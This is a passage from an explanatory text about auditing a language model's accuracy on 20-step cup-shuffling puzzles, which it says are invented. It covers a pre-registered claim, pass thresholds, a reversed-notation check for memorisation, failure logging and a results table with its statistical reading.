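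This audit builds on the cup test described earlier. The model and its results are invented. Before drawing any challenges, the tester writes down the following:

- **Claim.** The model's error rate on random 20-step challenges is below 10%. It may write out its work in up to 4,000 tokens but has no tools, and it runs on a computer without network access.
- **Main test.** There are 550 challenges, each in a new conversation, and the model may make 22 mistakes. By the earlier calculation, a model with 90% accuracy passes less than one time in a million, and one with 99% accuracy fails even less often.
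- **Changed rule.** A second test of the same size reverses the notation, in case the model has trained on the usual version.
- **Repeated shuffles.** The model also receives all 120 sequences that repeat one rearrangement 20 times. These have no pass mark and don't affect the other verdicts.
- **Mistakes.** Wrong, unreadable and unfinished answers all count as mistakes, and so do refusals. If the computer crashes before the model replies, the tester sends the same challenge again and records the crash.
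- **Practice.** The tester tries out the wording and the program that reads the answers on 20 challenges from a different seed. After that, nothing changes.

For every challenge, the tester logs the exact prompt, the full reply, the model version and settings, the number of tokens, whether the reply reached the limit, and the answer the program extracted. For every mistake, they also log the first wrong row and the type of failure. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) sorts failures on puzzles into invalid moves, unreadable outputs, loops and stopping too early. In the cup task, an invalid row might be 4 2 2 5 3, which repeats cup 2 and omits cup 1.

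| Part of the audit | Challenges | Mistakes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual notation | 550 | 9 | pass |
| Reversed notation | 550 | 41 | fail |
| One rearrangement repeated | 120 | 28 | none |

The main result supports the claim. It is also evidence against any error rate above 3%, because a model with a 3% error rate would make nine or fewer mistakes only about 3% of the time. Two of the nine wrong replies reached the token limit. The tester reports this but still counts them as mistakes, since the limit was part of the claim.

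In the second result, the model made 41 mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy would almost never make that many, so this one is less accurate than that when the notation is reversed. But it failed only 7.5% of the challenges, and a model with 90% accuracy would do that well only about 1 time in 40. Its true accuracy is probably between 90% and 99%, the two levels the test was built to separate, so "incapable" would be too strong. In the log, 30 of the 41 wrong answers were exactly what the usual notation would give. In those cases, the model apparently kept track of the cups but applied the familiar rule.

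The 28 mistakes on repeated shuffles don't change the main verdict, but they matter to someone who always shuffles the same way. That person should expect a wrong answer for about one rearrangement in four, so the tester can recommend the model to them only together with the extractor.
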